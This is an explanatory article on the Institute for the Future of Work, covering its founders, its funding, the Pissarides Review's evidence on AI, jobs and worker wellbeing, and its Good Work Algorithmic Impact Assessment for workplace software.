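# The Institute for the Future of Work: Anna Thomas, Christopher Pissarides and AI at work

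## Who founded the Institute for the Future of Work, and what do they argue?

The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) is a research charity in London that studies how artificial intelligence and automation change people's jobs. Employment barrister Anna Thomas, Nobel laureate economist Christopher Pissarides and engineer Naomi Climer founded it in 2018. It publishes research, writes guidance for employers and presses the UK government for new laws on AI at work. Its founders argue that a country should judge technological change by its effect on the quality of jobs as well as their number. They also argue that this effect depends on how governments and employers choose to use the technology.

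### From commission to charity

IFOW grew out of the Future of Work Commission (2017), an inquiry into technology and British jobs. Tom Watson MP, then deputy leader of the Labour Party, convened it in September 2016 and chaired it with the barrister Helen Mountfield QC. Thomas was its head of policy, and wrote in HuffPost UK's *We Have No Time To Lose In Equipping Britain* that she had set it up for Watson. The commissioners said their report was independent of Labour and did not state party policy. They blamed falling real wages and rising inequality on governments' failure to act, and denied that technology made either inevitable.

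They launched the report in London on 11 December 2017. Climer and the technologist Anne-Marie Imafidon were among the commissioners who spoke that day, in a discussion recorded by the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET, *Future of Work*, 2018). On 19 March 2018, the founders incorporated a company called The Future of Work. Companies House's *Company Overview* lists six first directors, three of whom (Climer, Imafidon and Mountfield) came from the commission. The company added "Institute" to its name on 30 May and became a registered charity on 15 November.

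Climer announced the new body in a speech at Chatham House, the London international affairs institute. The law firm Fieldfisher, whose partner Graeme Nuttall became a trustee, reported the speech the same day. Climer probably gave it in May 2018, because Thomas's HuffPost article includes the same statement from Climer and mentions the launch of Google's human-sounding voice-bot, which the company presented that month.

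Thomas gave her reasons for a permanent institute in that article. Forecasts of automation at the time mostly measured what machines could do. They varied wildly because each research team set its own threshold for calling an occupation "automated", and they meant little to people such as the Virgin call-centre staff in Swansea who had just received redundancy warnings. She wanted research on particular places and industries, and a way for policymakers to hear about workers' experience before making decisions. Pissarides similarly asked for pilots and blueprints as well as books in an interview with Thomas (2018), *Sir Christopher Pissarides on a Roadmap for the Future of Work*. He also wanted a British counterpart to "Work 4.0", the German government's public consultation on what people wanted from work.

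### Who runs it and who pays for it

The founders came from different professions. Thomas practised employment law and acted as counsel to the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, according to the Institute for the Future of Work's *The team*. Pissarides is Regius Professor of Economics at the London School of Economics and won the 2010 Nobel Prize for his work on why labour markets are slow to match people with jobs. Climer had been president of Sony Media Cloud Services and was the first woman president of the Institution of Engineering and Technology.

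Thomas still helps to run the institute. In February 2024 Abigail Gilbert, until then a senior researcher there, joined her as co-director, according to the institute's *Announcing our new trustees, and new IFOW leadership* (2024). Imafidon had replaced Climer as chair on 1 January.

IFOW's own pages give inconsistent titles for its leaders. The 2024 announcement named Imafidon "Co-Chair", while the team page lists her as chair of trustees, Thomas as "Founding Director" and Gilbert as "Co-Executive Director". The Institute for the Future of Work's *We're recruiting* (2026), a February advertisement for a treasurer, refers to a single "Executive Director", and the institute's home page still lists Pissarides as co-chair. The Charity Commission's official register is the better guide, at least to the board. Its *Trustees* list for 2026 names nine people, with Imafidon as chair, and includes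 neither Pissarides nor Climer, so both are now co-founders without a seat on the board.

IFOW is small, with eight employees in 2024, according to Open Charities' *Institute For The Future Of Work*. The Charity Commission's *Financial history* shows that it took in about £978,000 and spent £808,000 in the year to August 2024. Its income four years earlier was £229,000.

Most of the growth came from the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that pays for social research. It supplied £717,702, or about 82%, of the £880,061 that IFOW received in the year to August 2023. The money paid for the Pissarides Review, IFOW's research programme on automation, work and wellbeing. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2023) gives the whole grant as £1.8 million on one page and £1.3 million on another. Smaller sums came that year from Trust for London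 (£55,000), the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust (£47,936), the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection (£19,926), and the Open Society Foundation (£6,123). Pissarides, a trustee at the time, received £20,800 as a consultant for leading the Nuffield project, and £26,000 the year before.

IFOW states in *Funding and partnerships* that funders gain no influence over its activities. None of the 2023 grants came from a company selling AI, which makes that easier to believe. The more practical worry seems to be that IFOW draws four-fifths of its income from one project and will have to replace that money when the project ends.

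### Good work and algorithmic management

The Institute for the Future of Work has tried to give "good work" a fixed meaning. Its *The Good Work Charter*, dated 10 October 2018, has ten principles. Everyone should have access to good work, fair pay, fair conditions and equal treatment without discrimination. Work should promote dignity, autonomy, and physical and mental wellbeing. People should have support from institutions that can represent them, a say in their working conditions, and lifelong learning with career guidance.

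Experts from several disciplines drafted the Charter's principles using the Delphi method, in which panel members answer questions in rounds and revise their answers after seeing each other's. IFOW then added three evidence reviews, workshops, a public dialogue and a call for evidence. The Charter is intended for a range of users. An employer might use it as a checklist before buying software, an engineer while designing software, and an investor when choosing between companies.

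IFOW expects the Charter's principles to support one another, so that better conditions, for example, also improve wellbeing. They often will, but the Charter doesn't rank the principles for cases where they conflict, as when a scheduling system gives staff more predictable hours but less say over them. Measuring good work is even harder. IFOW's Good Work Monitor, an index of English local authorities outside London, combines the unemployment rate, labour force participation, the shares of people in routine and in professional or managerial jobs, median pay, and the share working satisfactory hours. These statistics are sensible, but none directly measures dignity, autonomy or participation, the parts of the Charter that most distinguish good work from merely well-paid work.

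Those are also the parts most exposed to algorithmic management, the use of software to hire, schedule, direct, monitor, assess or dismiss workers. In a warehouse, for instance, a program can set the rate at which staff pick items, log each item through a handheld scanner and flag the slowest workers for a warning. No one has lost a job to a machine, and pay may not have changed, but the pickers have less control over the pace of their day, and there may be nobody in the building who can explain a warning.

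An employment lawyer sees a particular difficulty in this, because a worker who suspects discrimination needs to know that a decision was made, who made it and on what grounds, and software can hide all three from the worker and sometimes from the manager. This difficulty underlies the theme the trustees named "Shifting Power" in their 2023 report, which is that technology is moving power within workplaces and straining the usual ways of holding employers to account. IFOW's work on assessment and regulation starts from this concern.

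### Why unemployment and vacancies exist side by side

The economic half of IFOW's thinking comes from the theory for which Pissarides shared the Nobel Prize with Peter Diamond and Dale Mortensen. In the simplest textbook market, wages adjust until everyone who wants a job at the going rate has one, and willing workers and unfilled jobs cannot coexist for long. In real economies they always do. A job seeker does not know which firms are hiring. The right vacancy may be in another city, or call for training the applicant lacks. Economists call such obstacles labour market frictions, and they summarise the effect in a matching function, often written as

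M = A × U^α × V^(1−α)

Here M is the number of hires in a month, U the number of job seekers and V the number of vacancies. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly hires depend on seekers relative to vacancies, and A measures how efficiently the market matches the two. More seekers or more vacancies lead to more hires, but hiring takes time even when there are many of both.

A hypothetical town has 1,050 workers, of whom 1,000 have jobs and 50 are looking, and its firms have 50 vacancies. If α is one half and A is 0.4, the firms hire 0.4 × √(50 × 50) = 20 people a month. If 2% of existing jobs end each month, 20 people also lose work, so the number of unemployed people and the number of vacancies both stay at 50. The people who are unemployed keep changing, and the average search lasts two and a half months. Unemployment is 4.8%, with one vacancy for every unemployed person.

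Now let a new technology change the skills that employers want, so that fewer applicants fit and A drops to 0.3. Vacancies stay at 50. Unemployment rises until hires once more equal losses, which happens at about 83 people, or 7.9%. The town offers as many open jobs as before and has become slower at filling them. (In the full theory the number of vacancies moves too, because firms advertise only while the expected profit from a new worker covers the cost of finding one.)

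This is why Pissarides talks so much about transition. In a lecture on 20 March 2026, summarised in Peking University's *AI Won't Take Your Job* (2026), he named three frictions that slow the response to AI: people do not know where the new opportunities are; AI firms cluster in a few cities, such as San Jose and Shanghai; and workers lack the skills, which he considered the most serious obstacle. Training and better information about jobs both affect A, and governments can pay for either.

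### What Pissarides expects from AI

Pissarides's basic position has hardly changed since IFOW began. In June 2018 he told Thomas that policy, more than the technology's capabilities, would determine the speed and outcome of the change. In *Automation Technologies and Jobs*, his slides for an International Monetary Fund webinar, Pissarides (2025) argued that employers have more choice over AI than they had over earlier technologies, and can use it either to make workers more productive or to replace them. At Peking University he said that some jobs would disappear and most would turn into something else. A job is a bundle of tasks, and machines take over some of them. Bank tellers, for example, stopped counting cash, and banks hired relationship managers to look after customers. "If we do it properly," he added, "there isn't going to be any mass unemployment."

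Earlier waves of machinery destroyed many occupations but did not end employment. That AI will follow the same course is a prediction, and Pissarides himself has given a reason for caution. In a public lecture at the University of Cyprus, reported in the Politis newspaper article *AI is changing work but not as we fear*, he called AI perhaps the hardest technology economists have had to analyse, because it affects thinking as well as physical labour, and tasks in almost every profession.

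Pissarides is more pessimistic about growth than most AI enthusiasts. In a July 2026 Bloomberg interview, published in The Star as *AI won’t bring back era of rapid growth, says Nobel Prize winner*, he said that AI had so far done little for productivity and that up to four in ten jobs in the US and UK, in fields such as nursing and hospitality, would be largely unaffected. He doubted that AI would match the computer boom of the 1980s and 1990s. On 6 July he told the Royal Economic Society's conference in Newcastle that "the days of fast productivity growth are over".

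Part of the reasoning is arithmetic. If the unaffected jobs produce 40% of output and their productivity doesn't grow, productivity in the other jobs would have to grow by 5% a year for productivity in the whole economy to grow by 3%.

These claims are not equally certain. Productivity has barely responded to AI so far, but that is a weak guide to what comes next. In Cyprus, Pissarides pointed out that major technologies usually pay off only after firms reorganise around them, and said he expected the same of AI. The four-in-ten figure is a loose estimate ("up to 40%, or at least a big number", in his words) that depends on what AI can do at the time of counting. When he forecast the end of fast growth, he stressed how uncertain the technology's future is. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, sees the same slow start but thinks AI "may well ride to the rescue".

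Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has made one of the starkest opposing forecasts. He warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. The matching function shows where he and Pissarides disagree. Frictions explain why people are slow to reach new jobs, but they don't guarantee that new jobs will appear. If the imaginary town returns to its original efficiency, with A at 0.4, but its vacancies fall from 50 to 20 because software now does the work that firms would have advertised, unemployment settles at about 110 people, or 10.5%. Even good retraining schemes would then do much less to reduce it.

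Whether that happens depends on how much of the newly created work AI can also do. Pissarides told his Peking audience that "AI cannot do things on its own", although in Cyprus he had already described AI agents that take on complete assignments, such as organising a trip. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. That removes one of his reasons for being confident that vacancies will continue, but they still could, since firms may want more of whatever becomes cheaper to make.

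Recent work by the consultancy McKinsey supports Pissarides on the number of jobs but is less reassuring about the transition. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) project that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. They also estimate that about 11 million American workers in shrinking occupations (the range is six to 16 million) may need to move to new jobs, and that only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. If these projections are roughly right, most of the danger lies in the frictions in moving between jobs that Pissarides has spent his career studying, and his forecast depends heavily on his condition "if we do it properly". That condition also makes the forecast hard to test, because he could blame any future rise in unemployment on governments that did it badly.

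## What did the Pissarides Review find about AI, jobs and wellbeing?

The Pissarides Review was IFOW's attempt to use data to test claims its founders had until then mostly just argued for. Pissarides led the project for three years, with colleagues from Imperial College London, Warwick Business School and University College London. WORKTECH Academy's *Worker wellbeing impacted by exposure to AI, robotics and wearables* describes it as a £1.8 million project, the higher of the two figures in IFOW's accounts. IFOW published the final report, *The Pissarides Review into the Future of Work and Wellbeing*, in January 2025, and three more papers followed in February 2026.

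One research team compared English regions and analysed job adverts, another surveyed and visited firms, and a third questioned workers. All three were looking for the frictions that keep people and firms from making good use of new technology.

### A model of automation with three levels

Forecasters usually ask which tasks a machine could do. The Review's model also includes the person who does them. At the level of the single job, it considers the technology, the task and the worker's capabilities, Amartya Sen's term for what a person is really able to do and be. A nurse may have a skill, for example, but her capabilities also depend on whether she gets the chance to use it or to learn another. At the level of the firm, managers choose how to combine people and machines. The widest level is the "innovation system" of investors, universities, infrastructure and regulators, which affects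 what technology firms can buy and what they want from it.

IFOW's Abigail Gilbert had worked out seven "archetypes" of automation at the firm level. The familiar ones are displacement, in which technology takes over work, and creation, in which it leads to new work. In high-discretion augmentation, people work alongside a machine and have more room for judgement, while in low-discretion augmentation they have less. Intensification means more or faster work. Telepresence lets someone do a job remotely, as when an engineer guides a repair through a camera on a colleague's helmet.

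Matching is probably the least obvious. Suppose a home-care agency buys software that assigns each visit to the nearest free carer. The software now decides which hours each carer gets and how much notice they have. A forecast based on the carers' tasks would show no change, because they still wash and feed the same clients.

The same technology can produce several archetypes. In an NHS hospital that the Warwick team studied, a surgical robot spared surgeons physical strain and gave them new skills, while scrub nurses lost the more interesting parts of their work. Software at a chain of charity shops cut delivery costs but dictated the van drivers' routes without accounting for what they knew about local traffic. At a maker of vehicle safety equipment, welders helped to program a welding robot and gained more control over their shifts. The archetypes describe these differences well but don't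 predict which one will result. The Review also never tested the model as a whole, because its firm survey and its worker survey covered different workplaces.

### Regions and skills

The Disruption Index scores 33 English regions on two scales. A Technological Transformation Index combines 11 indicators of investment, innovation and technology use, and a Readiness Index combines 16 indicators of education, workforce and internet access. The researchers converted each indicator to a number between 0 and 1:

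score = (region's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

If the region with the fewest research staff has 100 and the region with the most has 500, a region with 200 scores (200 − 100) / (500 − 100), or 0.25. The researchers then averaged the scores, giving equal weight to each main group of indicators.

Inner London West had the highest transformation score in 2020, at 0.70. Berkshire, Buckinghamshire and Oxfordshire followed with 0.50, Inner London East with 0.48 and East Anglia with 0.42. No other region reached 0.4, and Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly scored 0.06.

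These scores are better evidence that a gap exists than of how wide it is. The researchers kept outlying values, so one region with exceptional venture capital pushes all the others towards zero on that indicator. Another indicator is a plain count of adverts for technology skills, which favours populous regions. Venture capital for technology firms in England was concentrated, though. The top five regions received 81% of it in 2016 and 85% in 2020, while the total rose from £2.5 billion to £6.1 billion.

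Regions differed much less in readiness. Pissarides and his co-author Bertha Rohenkohl concluded that a lack of skills or broadband does not explain why much of the country gets little investment. They think graduates move to where the investment already is, which attracts more of it. That is plausible, but the index doesn't track people as they move, and its data end in the first year of the pandemic.

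To study changes in skills, the team used tens of millions of adverts from the job search engine Adzuna, which covers an estimated 90% of British online vacancies. They called a skill "new" if adverts mentioned it at least three times as often in 2022 as in 2016, and "old" if mentions had halved. They found 174 new skills and 437 old ones, together about 16% of all the skills in the data. The new skills included machine learning and cybersecurity, and the old ones included the web languages PHP and HTML5.

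"New" is misleading, since the 174 also include familiar skills such as critical thinking and creativity, which employers had started asking for far more often. Employers also asked for broader combinations of skills. By 2022 the average advert for an IT professional mentioned 13.9 categories of skill, against 3.6 for a cleaner, and 34% of all vacancies mentioned at least one IT skill. Adverts record what employers say they want, which can differ from what the job involves. For example, teaching appeared to be changing slowly, but that may only be because schools write "teaching skills" without listing specific ones.

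### Why surveys disagree about how many firms use AI

The Review's best-known number comes from its survey of senior executives at 1,012 firms, which Hayton, Rohenkohl and colleagues (2023) reported in *What drives UK firms to adopt AI and robotics*. About 79% said their firm had introduced "AI, robotic, or automated software" for a cognitive task in the previous three years, and almost the same share said it had introduced such equipment for a physical task.

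Other surveys give much lower figures. *Artificial intelligence technologies and employee pay in the United Kingdom* (Schulz, Valizade and Stuart, 2025) reports that only one in five of the 2,001 employers surveyed by Digit, a publicly funded research centre on digital work, had invested in AI in the previous five years. According to *What Drives AI and Robot Adoption*, a paper from the Skills and Employment Survey 2024, around 15% of UK businesses, but 68% of large companies, had adopted at least one AI technology as of 2022.

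The two surveys differ most in their questions. An executive could truthfully say yes to the Review's question because of a payroll program or an automatic email reply, even if neither used AI. Digit's interviewers asked about investment in specific kinds of AI, such as robotics, language processing and recognition software.

The samples differ too. Hayton's team left out firms with fewer than 20 employees and deliberately oversampled large ones, so 57% of their sample had at least 250 staff. Financial and information firms made up over a third of the sample. The team's 79% is an unweighted share of the firms that answered, whereas Schulz and colleagues weighted their descriptive figures to correct for industry, region and size.

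By a rough calculation, firm size alone could account for a total of about 45%, if 68% of the Review's firms with 250 or more staff used AI and 15% of the rest did. The other 34 percentage points would have to come mainly from the wider question, the mix of industries, or a greater willingness among technology enthusiasts to take part. Timing probably explains less, because the Review's firms were looking back from 2023, which overlaps with Digit's interviews from January 2021 to September 2023.

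So 79% is a reasonable estimate of how many medium and large firms have adopted some kind of automation. It isn't an estimate of how many British firms use AI, though the final report makes it easy to read it that way by citing it as evidence of rapid adoption of technology, "and AI in particular".

Of the 864 firms that had adopted new technology, 684 said it had created jobs and 483 said it had eliminated or replaced some, so many reported both. The survey did not count the jobs, so we can't tell from it whether employment rose or fell overall. About 69% of executives thought job quality had improved, and only 5% thought it had got worse.

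Hayton and colleagues also found that firms that trained, informed and consulted their staff reported better results. Managers' enthusiasm for the technology was associated with better reported job quality in regions with above-average readiness, but with worse job quality where readiness was below average. These findings are the main statistical support for the Review's argument that management and place determine how technology affects work. Their weakness is that one executive per firm described the technology, the treatment of staff and the results, and a manager who is proud of the company may rate all three generously. The survey also didn't measure output, so the Review's claim that involving workers raises productivity rests on its eleven workplace visits and on other people's research.

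### What workers reported

Workers were less positive about technology than executives were. In a survey of over 5,000 employees, about 44% said technology had increased surveillance of themselves or their colleagues, while 41% said it had given them more opportunity to communicate with colleagues. More than half said they had gained chances to learn.

Soffia, Leiva-Granados and colleagues (2024) compared people who often used a given technology with people who did not, across 18 aspects of job quality. For health, the same team used a standard questionnaire, the EQ-5D-3L, which asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. It yields a score on which 1 is full health and 0 is equivalent to death. The results by technology were:

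| Technology | Frequent users more often reported improvement in | Frequent users more often reported deterioration in | Health-related quality of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops, smartphones, messaging | Learning, flexibility, use of own ideas, safety | Career prospects | Higher |
| Wearables | Pay, regular hours, fair evaluation, career prospects | Job security, workload, repetition, safety, antisocial hours, monitoring | Lower |
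| AI software | Pay, decision-making, use of own ideas, communication, flexibility, career prospects | Job security | Lower |
| Robotics | Pay, regular hours, fair evaluation, career prospects | Job security | Lower |

About 61% of workers often used laptops and similar tools, and just over a fifth often used AI. Athletech News reported that "wearables" included smartwatches, GPS devices and other sensors. It also reported that even moderate exposure to robotics was associated with lower quality of life.

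For laptops and learning, the odds ratio was above 1.6, which is a substantial difference. If people who rarely used such tools had a 50% chance of reporting an improvement, frequent users would have a chance of about 62%. For health, the Institute for the Future of Work's *Does technology use impact UK workers' quality of life?* (2024) gives the direction of each relationship but not its size. That is a serious omission, because in a sample of nearly 5,000 a difference too small for anyone to notice can still be statistically significant. The health questionnaire also isn't very sensitive to differences among workers, since most of them can walk and wash without difficulty.

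AI users reported better jobs in many respects but had lower quality of life. Soffia's team think workers' fear of losing their jobs cancels out many of the gains. Participants in their focus groups talked about this fear, and a bookkeeper called hers "a dying industry". The team also found little sign that new technology had relieved people of routine work.

These findings don't show that AI made anyone less healthy, because the researchers questioned each worker only once and employers don't hand out technology at random. A warehouse picker with a wrist scanner may have back pain because of the lifting. An office manager with a laptop probably has better pay and an easier working day than the picker, and would have them without the laptop. An anxious person may also be quicker to notice monitoring, in which case the anxiety came first. Controlling for age or occupation reduces these problems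 but can't remove them, because two people in the same occupation can have very different employers.

Magdalena Soffia told The Guardian, in remarks that TechSpot repeated, that her team did not want to claim "some sort of determinism". The economist Richard Layard made a stronger claim when he endorsed the study on IFOW's website, writing that it "shows clearly how new technology can damage workers’ wellbeing". To support that claim, researchers would need to follow the same people before and after their employers introduced the technology, and compare them with similar people whose employers did not. The final report says that without such data it is hard to tell whether the harm fades as workers get used to new systems.

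In *Analysing the distribution of capabilities in the UK workforce amidst technological change*, Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2025) scored 5,368 employees on how far they felt able to have stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. The average was 0.772 out of 1. Men scored slightly higher than women, but once the researchers allowed for other characteristics, the difference remained only among people who worked with AI. Scores were higher where employers put staff first, provided training and gave access to a union or similar body. The same difficulty arises here, because these conditions may raise people's capabilities, or people who already have more choice may find better employers.

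### The February 2026 papers

Two of the three later papers continue the worker research. The Institute for the Future of Work (2026) headlined its summary of them with the claim that the future of work is "made by institutions, not predetermined by technologies".

One paper tried to measure labour market frictions from the worker's side, using answers from over 4,000 employees. Some 26.5% had difficulty finding interesting jobs locally, and 20.0% lacked the time to search and apply. Lower-paid people and those who had been in the same job for a long time faced the most obstacles. These answers are useful because economists usually infer frictions from vacancies and unemployment and seldom ask workers about them. They also suggest that retraining, the usual remedy, would leave some of the problem unsolved, because it doesn't add good jobs to a town that has few and it takes time that a fifth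 of employees say they don't have.

The other paper, on 4,853 employees, importantly qualifies the Review's central argument. Employee-centred HR practices strengthened the benefits of laptops and similar tools, as IFOW would expect. But they did not reliably offset the risks of AI, wearables and robotics, and job security could suffer even in supportive workplaces. If good management were enough, well-managed firms should have shown much less harm. One explanation is that even a considerate employer can't promise that a job will exist in five years. IFOW concludes that training, governance and workers' representation need to keep pace with the technology, which may be right, but the paper doesn't test it.

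### AI and pay

The third paper is a briefing on a study by Schulz and colleagues, which the British Journal of Industrial Relations accepted after peer review. Digit and the Review's funder, the Nuffield Foundation, jointly funded the study, so it is not an outside check on the Review. The study combines Digit's employer survey with answers from 5,460 employees, who reported which of six pay bands they were in and how often they used AI, from "never" to "always".

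The researchers could not tell which employee worked for which employer, so they sorted both into 576 groups by industry, region and workplace size, and assigned each employee the average for employers in the same group. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits workers into groups with similar pay. Unlike a simple regression, the method can detect an effect that appears only above a certain level of use.

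People who used AI more earned more. In a regression, each step up the five-point scale of AI use was associated with pay 0.17 of a band higher, so someone who always used AI was about two-thirds of a pay band above someone who never did. Occupation predicted pay far better, and AI use ranked fourth among 13 predictors.

The largest relative gains went to workers with few or no qualifications and to those in the least skilled occupations, but only if they used AI most or all of the time. This would be a change from computers, which mostly favoured the highly educated. Schulz and colleagues cite studies of German firms that also link investment in digital technology to higher wages, though in those studies the least and most skilled workers may both gain more than people in the middle.

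This doesn't show that AI raised anyone's pay. The researchers point out that firms that pay well may be more likely to buy AI. Unqualified workers who used AI constantly in spring 2023, when the employee survey took place, were also unusual, and perhaps their employers had already picked them out as capable. The AI they used also predates the agents that now carry out whole assignments. A tool that helps inexperienced workers perform like better ones could well raise their pay, but an agent that does the entire job might leave employers with no reason to pay them. The same caution applies to most of the Review, since its adverts stop in 2022 and its firms answered by 2023.

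According to IFOW's summary, lower-paid workers gain only when employees take part in decisions, but the study's results are less clear-cut. Across all employees, heavy AI use combined with a say over pay was associated with lower pay than the two would separately suggest. When the researchers divided employees by qualification, the least qualified did gain where employers consulted or negotiated, and pay became more equal. But the consultation data came from the employer survey, so they describe what was typical of similar workplaces and don't show whether any particular worker had a say.

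Even if AI helps the lowest-paid workers most, it could still widen the gap between them and everyone else. Highly skilled workers use it considerably more often, so many more of them could benefit.

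## How does the institute assess AI systems in the workplace?

An audit tests a system against a standard, such as whether a hiring program selects men and women at similar rates. An algorithmic impact assessment is broader and begins before the system is in use. The people carrying it out try to predict how the system will affect people, change the design in response, and repeat the exercise once the system is running. IFOW studied audits of hiring software, concluded that they were too narrow, and in 2023 published its own impact assessment, which includes a technical audit.

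### What audits of hiring software missed

IFOW proposed impact assessments before it studied audits. In *Equality through transition*, a discussion paper from about 2019, Imafidon, Thomas and colleagues proposed that employers write down why they wanted a machine-learning system, tell staff about it, test it in advance and regularly assess it for discrimination. They drew on amendments to the Data Protection Bill tabled in the House of Commons in March 2018, which concerned an employer's duty to carry out algorithmic impact assessments. They argued that explaining how a model reached a decision does not justify basing the decision on the data it used.

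The research on hiring tools followed in spring 2020. Logan Graham led it before he became an AI adviser in Downing Street, and IFOW published it as *Artificial intelligence in hiring*. The fullest public summary of its criticisms is Corporate INTL's *Rush to Adopt New Tech Could Put Companies at Risk* (2020). Companies that made auditing tools rarely explained what they meant by fairness and often built the tools around US law. The tools measured bias at one point in time and did not track its effects. When they detected a problem, they often offered no way to fix it.

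A later review of 36 hiring tools, IFOW's *Algorithmic hiring systems* (2022), shows why the American assumptions matter. Few suppliers published anything about fairness, and those that did referred almost exclusively to guidance from the US regulator for equal employment. The guidance includes the "four-fifths rule":

lowest group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate ≥ 0.8

If an employer interviews 60% of male applicants, it must interview at least 48% of female applicants to pass the test. Interviewing 50% of women would be enough, because 50/60 is 0.83, which is above the 0.8 threshold. British tribunals don't use this test, so a rejected woman could still win under the Equality Act 2010 if the tool's criteria put women at a disadvantage and the employer couldn't justify them.

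Another weakness was that the suppliers predicted performance from a candidate's resemblance to the employer's best current staff, and none said it checked how recruits did afterwards. Comparing selection rates would not reveal this, because a tool could select men and women at equal rates and still be useless at choosing good employees.

Suppliers' usual remedy for bias was "blinding", which means removing characteristics such as gender from the data. IFOW's *Understanding AI at work* uses an invented case to show how it fails. Software at a clothing retailer called Brill recommends more pay rises for men than for women. The developer deletes the gender data, but the gap remains because the software relies on sales, and men have made more of them in the past. Giving sales less weight reduces the gap but makes the predictions less accurate. An auditor can measure both effects but can't tell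 Brill how much accuracy to give up.

IFOW's first method was an equality impact assessment. The technology-law body SCL reported in *Institute of Work* (2020) that it focused on four human choices: the system, its training data, the outcome it predicts and the variables it uses. Employers were to start the assessment before deploying a system and continue it afterwards.

### How the Good Work assessment works

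The *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (GWAIA) extends this approach from hiring to other management decisions, and from equality to all ten principles of IFOW's Good Work Charter. Abigail Gilbert, Thomas, Gwendolin Barnard and Stephanie Shier wrote the guidance, which IFOW published on 28 March 2023. IFOW (2023) set out the stages in order in its newsletter the following week. IFOW's entry for the assessment in a UK government catalogue adds detail on who takes part and what they record.

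A hypothetical warehouse can show how the stages fit together. It has 200 workers, 80 of them on zero-hours contracts, and its managers want to buy software that predicts orders and offers people shifts to match.

The employer starts with a context-based risk assessment, which brings together "accountable agents", the people formally responsible for complying with the law. At the warehouse, these might be the heads of operations, personnel and data protection. They question the supplier and write down the main choices in the software's design and planned use. They learn that the software offers more shifts to people who accept work at short notice. They then decide whether a full assessment is proportionate, which it clearly is here because the software affects people's income. But managers make this decision before they plan how to involve the wider workforce, so a firm that wanted to avoid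 scrutiny could stop at this point.

The next step is a stakeholder engagement report, which lists everyone the system may affect and explains how the employer will choose whom to consult. The method of choosing matters because a random sample can miss a small group. Suppose ten of the 200 workers are single parents. If the warehouse picks 20 workers at random, there is about a one-in-three chance that it picks none of those parents, who may have the most to lose. It would do better to recruit some people from each group.

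Managers and workers then carry out the pre-emptive risk and impact analysis. They map the values at stake, review the main design choices, record risks and write "user journey stories" that follow a person through the system. In one story at the warehouse, a mother turns down three shifts offered at two hours' notice because she has no childcare. The software lowers her priority, and the next month she gets 16 hours a week instead of 30. A technical audit might have found that women were getting fewer hours, but the story shows which rule is responsible, and the mother could have told the managers about it before they bought the software. IFOW also wants any technical audit described clearly enough for workers to scrutinise it.

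These findings go into a risk assessment report, which the employer uses to draw up an impact mitigation plan of design changes, entitlements and rewards. The warehouse might stop counting refusals of shifts offered at less than 48 hours' notice, guarantee a minimum number of weekly hours and pay £10 extra for each short-notice shift. If it needs 90 such shifts a month, the extra pay costs £900 a month.

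The plan will not settle every disagreement. The workers may want a week's notice, while the managers say that orders arrive only two days ahead. IFOW asks the employer to document its choices and to give staff ways to challenge them, but neither the newsletter nor the catalogue entry mentions a vote or a veto for workers. Unless a union can negotiate over the plan, the managers will probably decide.

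Continuous evaluation begins once the software is running. IFOW encourages employers to set up and pay for a workplace forum of the accountable agents and representatives of the staff who use the system. The forum monitors the software, hears challenges and records any redesign. IFOW sets no fixed date for a new assessment, so the warehouse would have to choose its own triggers for one. Sensible triggers would be a supplier's update, a fall of more than 10% in any group's average hours, or a proposal to use the shift data in disciplinary cases.

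By the end of the assessment, the warehouse has a file covering the supplier's disclosures, the design choices, the risks, how the warehouse involved workers, what it changed and how it plans to monitor the system. If the mother later brings a claim, she and her lawyer could ask for the file.

### Support and uptake

The Information Commissioner's Office funded the employers' guidance through its grants programme. Two researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, endorsed it at its launch. David Leslie called it "a major policy breakthrough", and Florian Ostmann said he looked forward to "continued work with IFOW". Both know the field well, but Ostmann was already an IFOW collaborator, and nobody had yet reported trying the design they praised.

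The catalogue listings are weaker evidence. IFOW wrote its own entry in the UK government's collection of AI assurance techniques, including the explanation of how the method fits the government's principles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also lists the method, with a disclaimer that the tools in its catalogue are "not vetted or endorsed" by the organisation or its members. A listing helps employers find the GWAIA, but it doesn't certify that the method works or that software assessed with it is safe or lawful. The OECD's pages for the *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment* and the earlier report, *Artificial Intelligence in Hiring*, record no use cases.

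The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, has shown more practical interest. IFOW says the TUC's working group on AI commissioned a version of its assessment for union representatives. *GWAIA* (Gilbert, Thomas and Brewin, 2024) is a short practical guide, and a longer companion covers the legal basis and the use of the assessment in collective bargaining. *Good work in an age of AI*, by Watson, who designed both guides, names the Alex Ferry Foundation as another supporter. The TUC offers the short guide in its *AI guides for union officers and reps*. This is the best outside evidence that an organisation with members in workplaces finds the method useful, though it doesn't show how many representatives have used it.

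Pilots would be even better evidence. IFOW has invited employers to run them, and in its government catalogue entry it mentioned supporting the method's use in a regulatory "sandbox" (a supervised trial). No named employer appears to have published a completed GWAIA or its results, so there is no public case showing what workers said, what the employer changed and whether anyone was better off a year later.

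### What the 2026 studies add

IFOW's closest recent work inside firms is a set of anonymised case studies with the CIPD, the professional body for human resources staff. BridgeAI, a programme of the government agency Innovate UK, supported the project. The project was action research, in which researchers help an organisation change while studying it. Personnel Today reported beforehand that the team would use interviews, employee surveys and workshops.

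IFOW's *Good Work Design and AI Adoption*, published on 18 May 2026, covers eight organisations in sectors including finance, healthcare, construction, legal services and the public sector. The CIPD says seven came from its own membership, so the eighth may have come from elsewhere. One of the eight, a public innovation company with fewer than 50 staff, introduced an AI tool for planning maintenance. It had no personnel department and relied on that of the larger public body it belonged to.

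IFOW's main conclusion is that adopting AI well depends on an overlooked factor, "work design", which covers how an organisation divides work into jobs and how much those jobs leave to people's judgement. This fits the Pissarides Review's finding that the same technology can affect two groups of staff in opposite ways.

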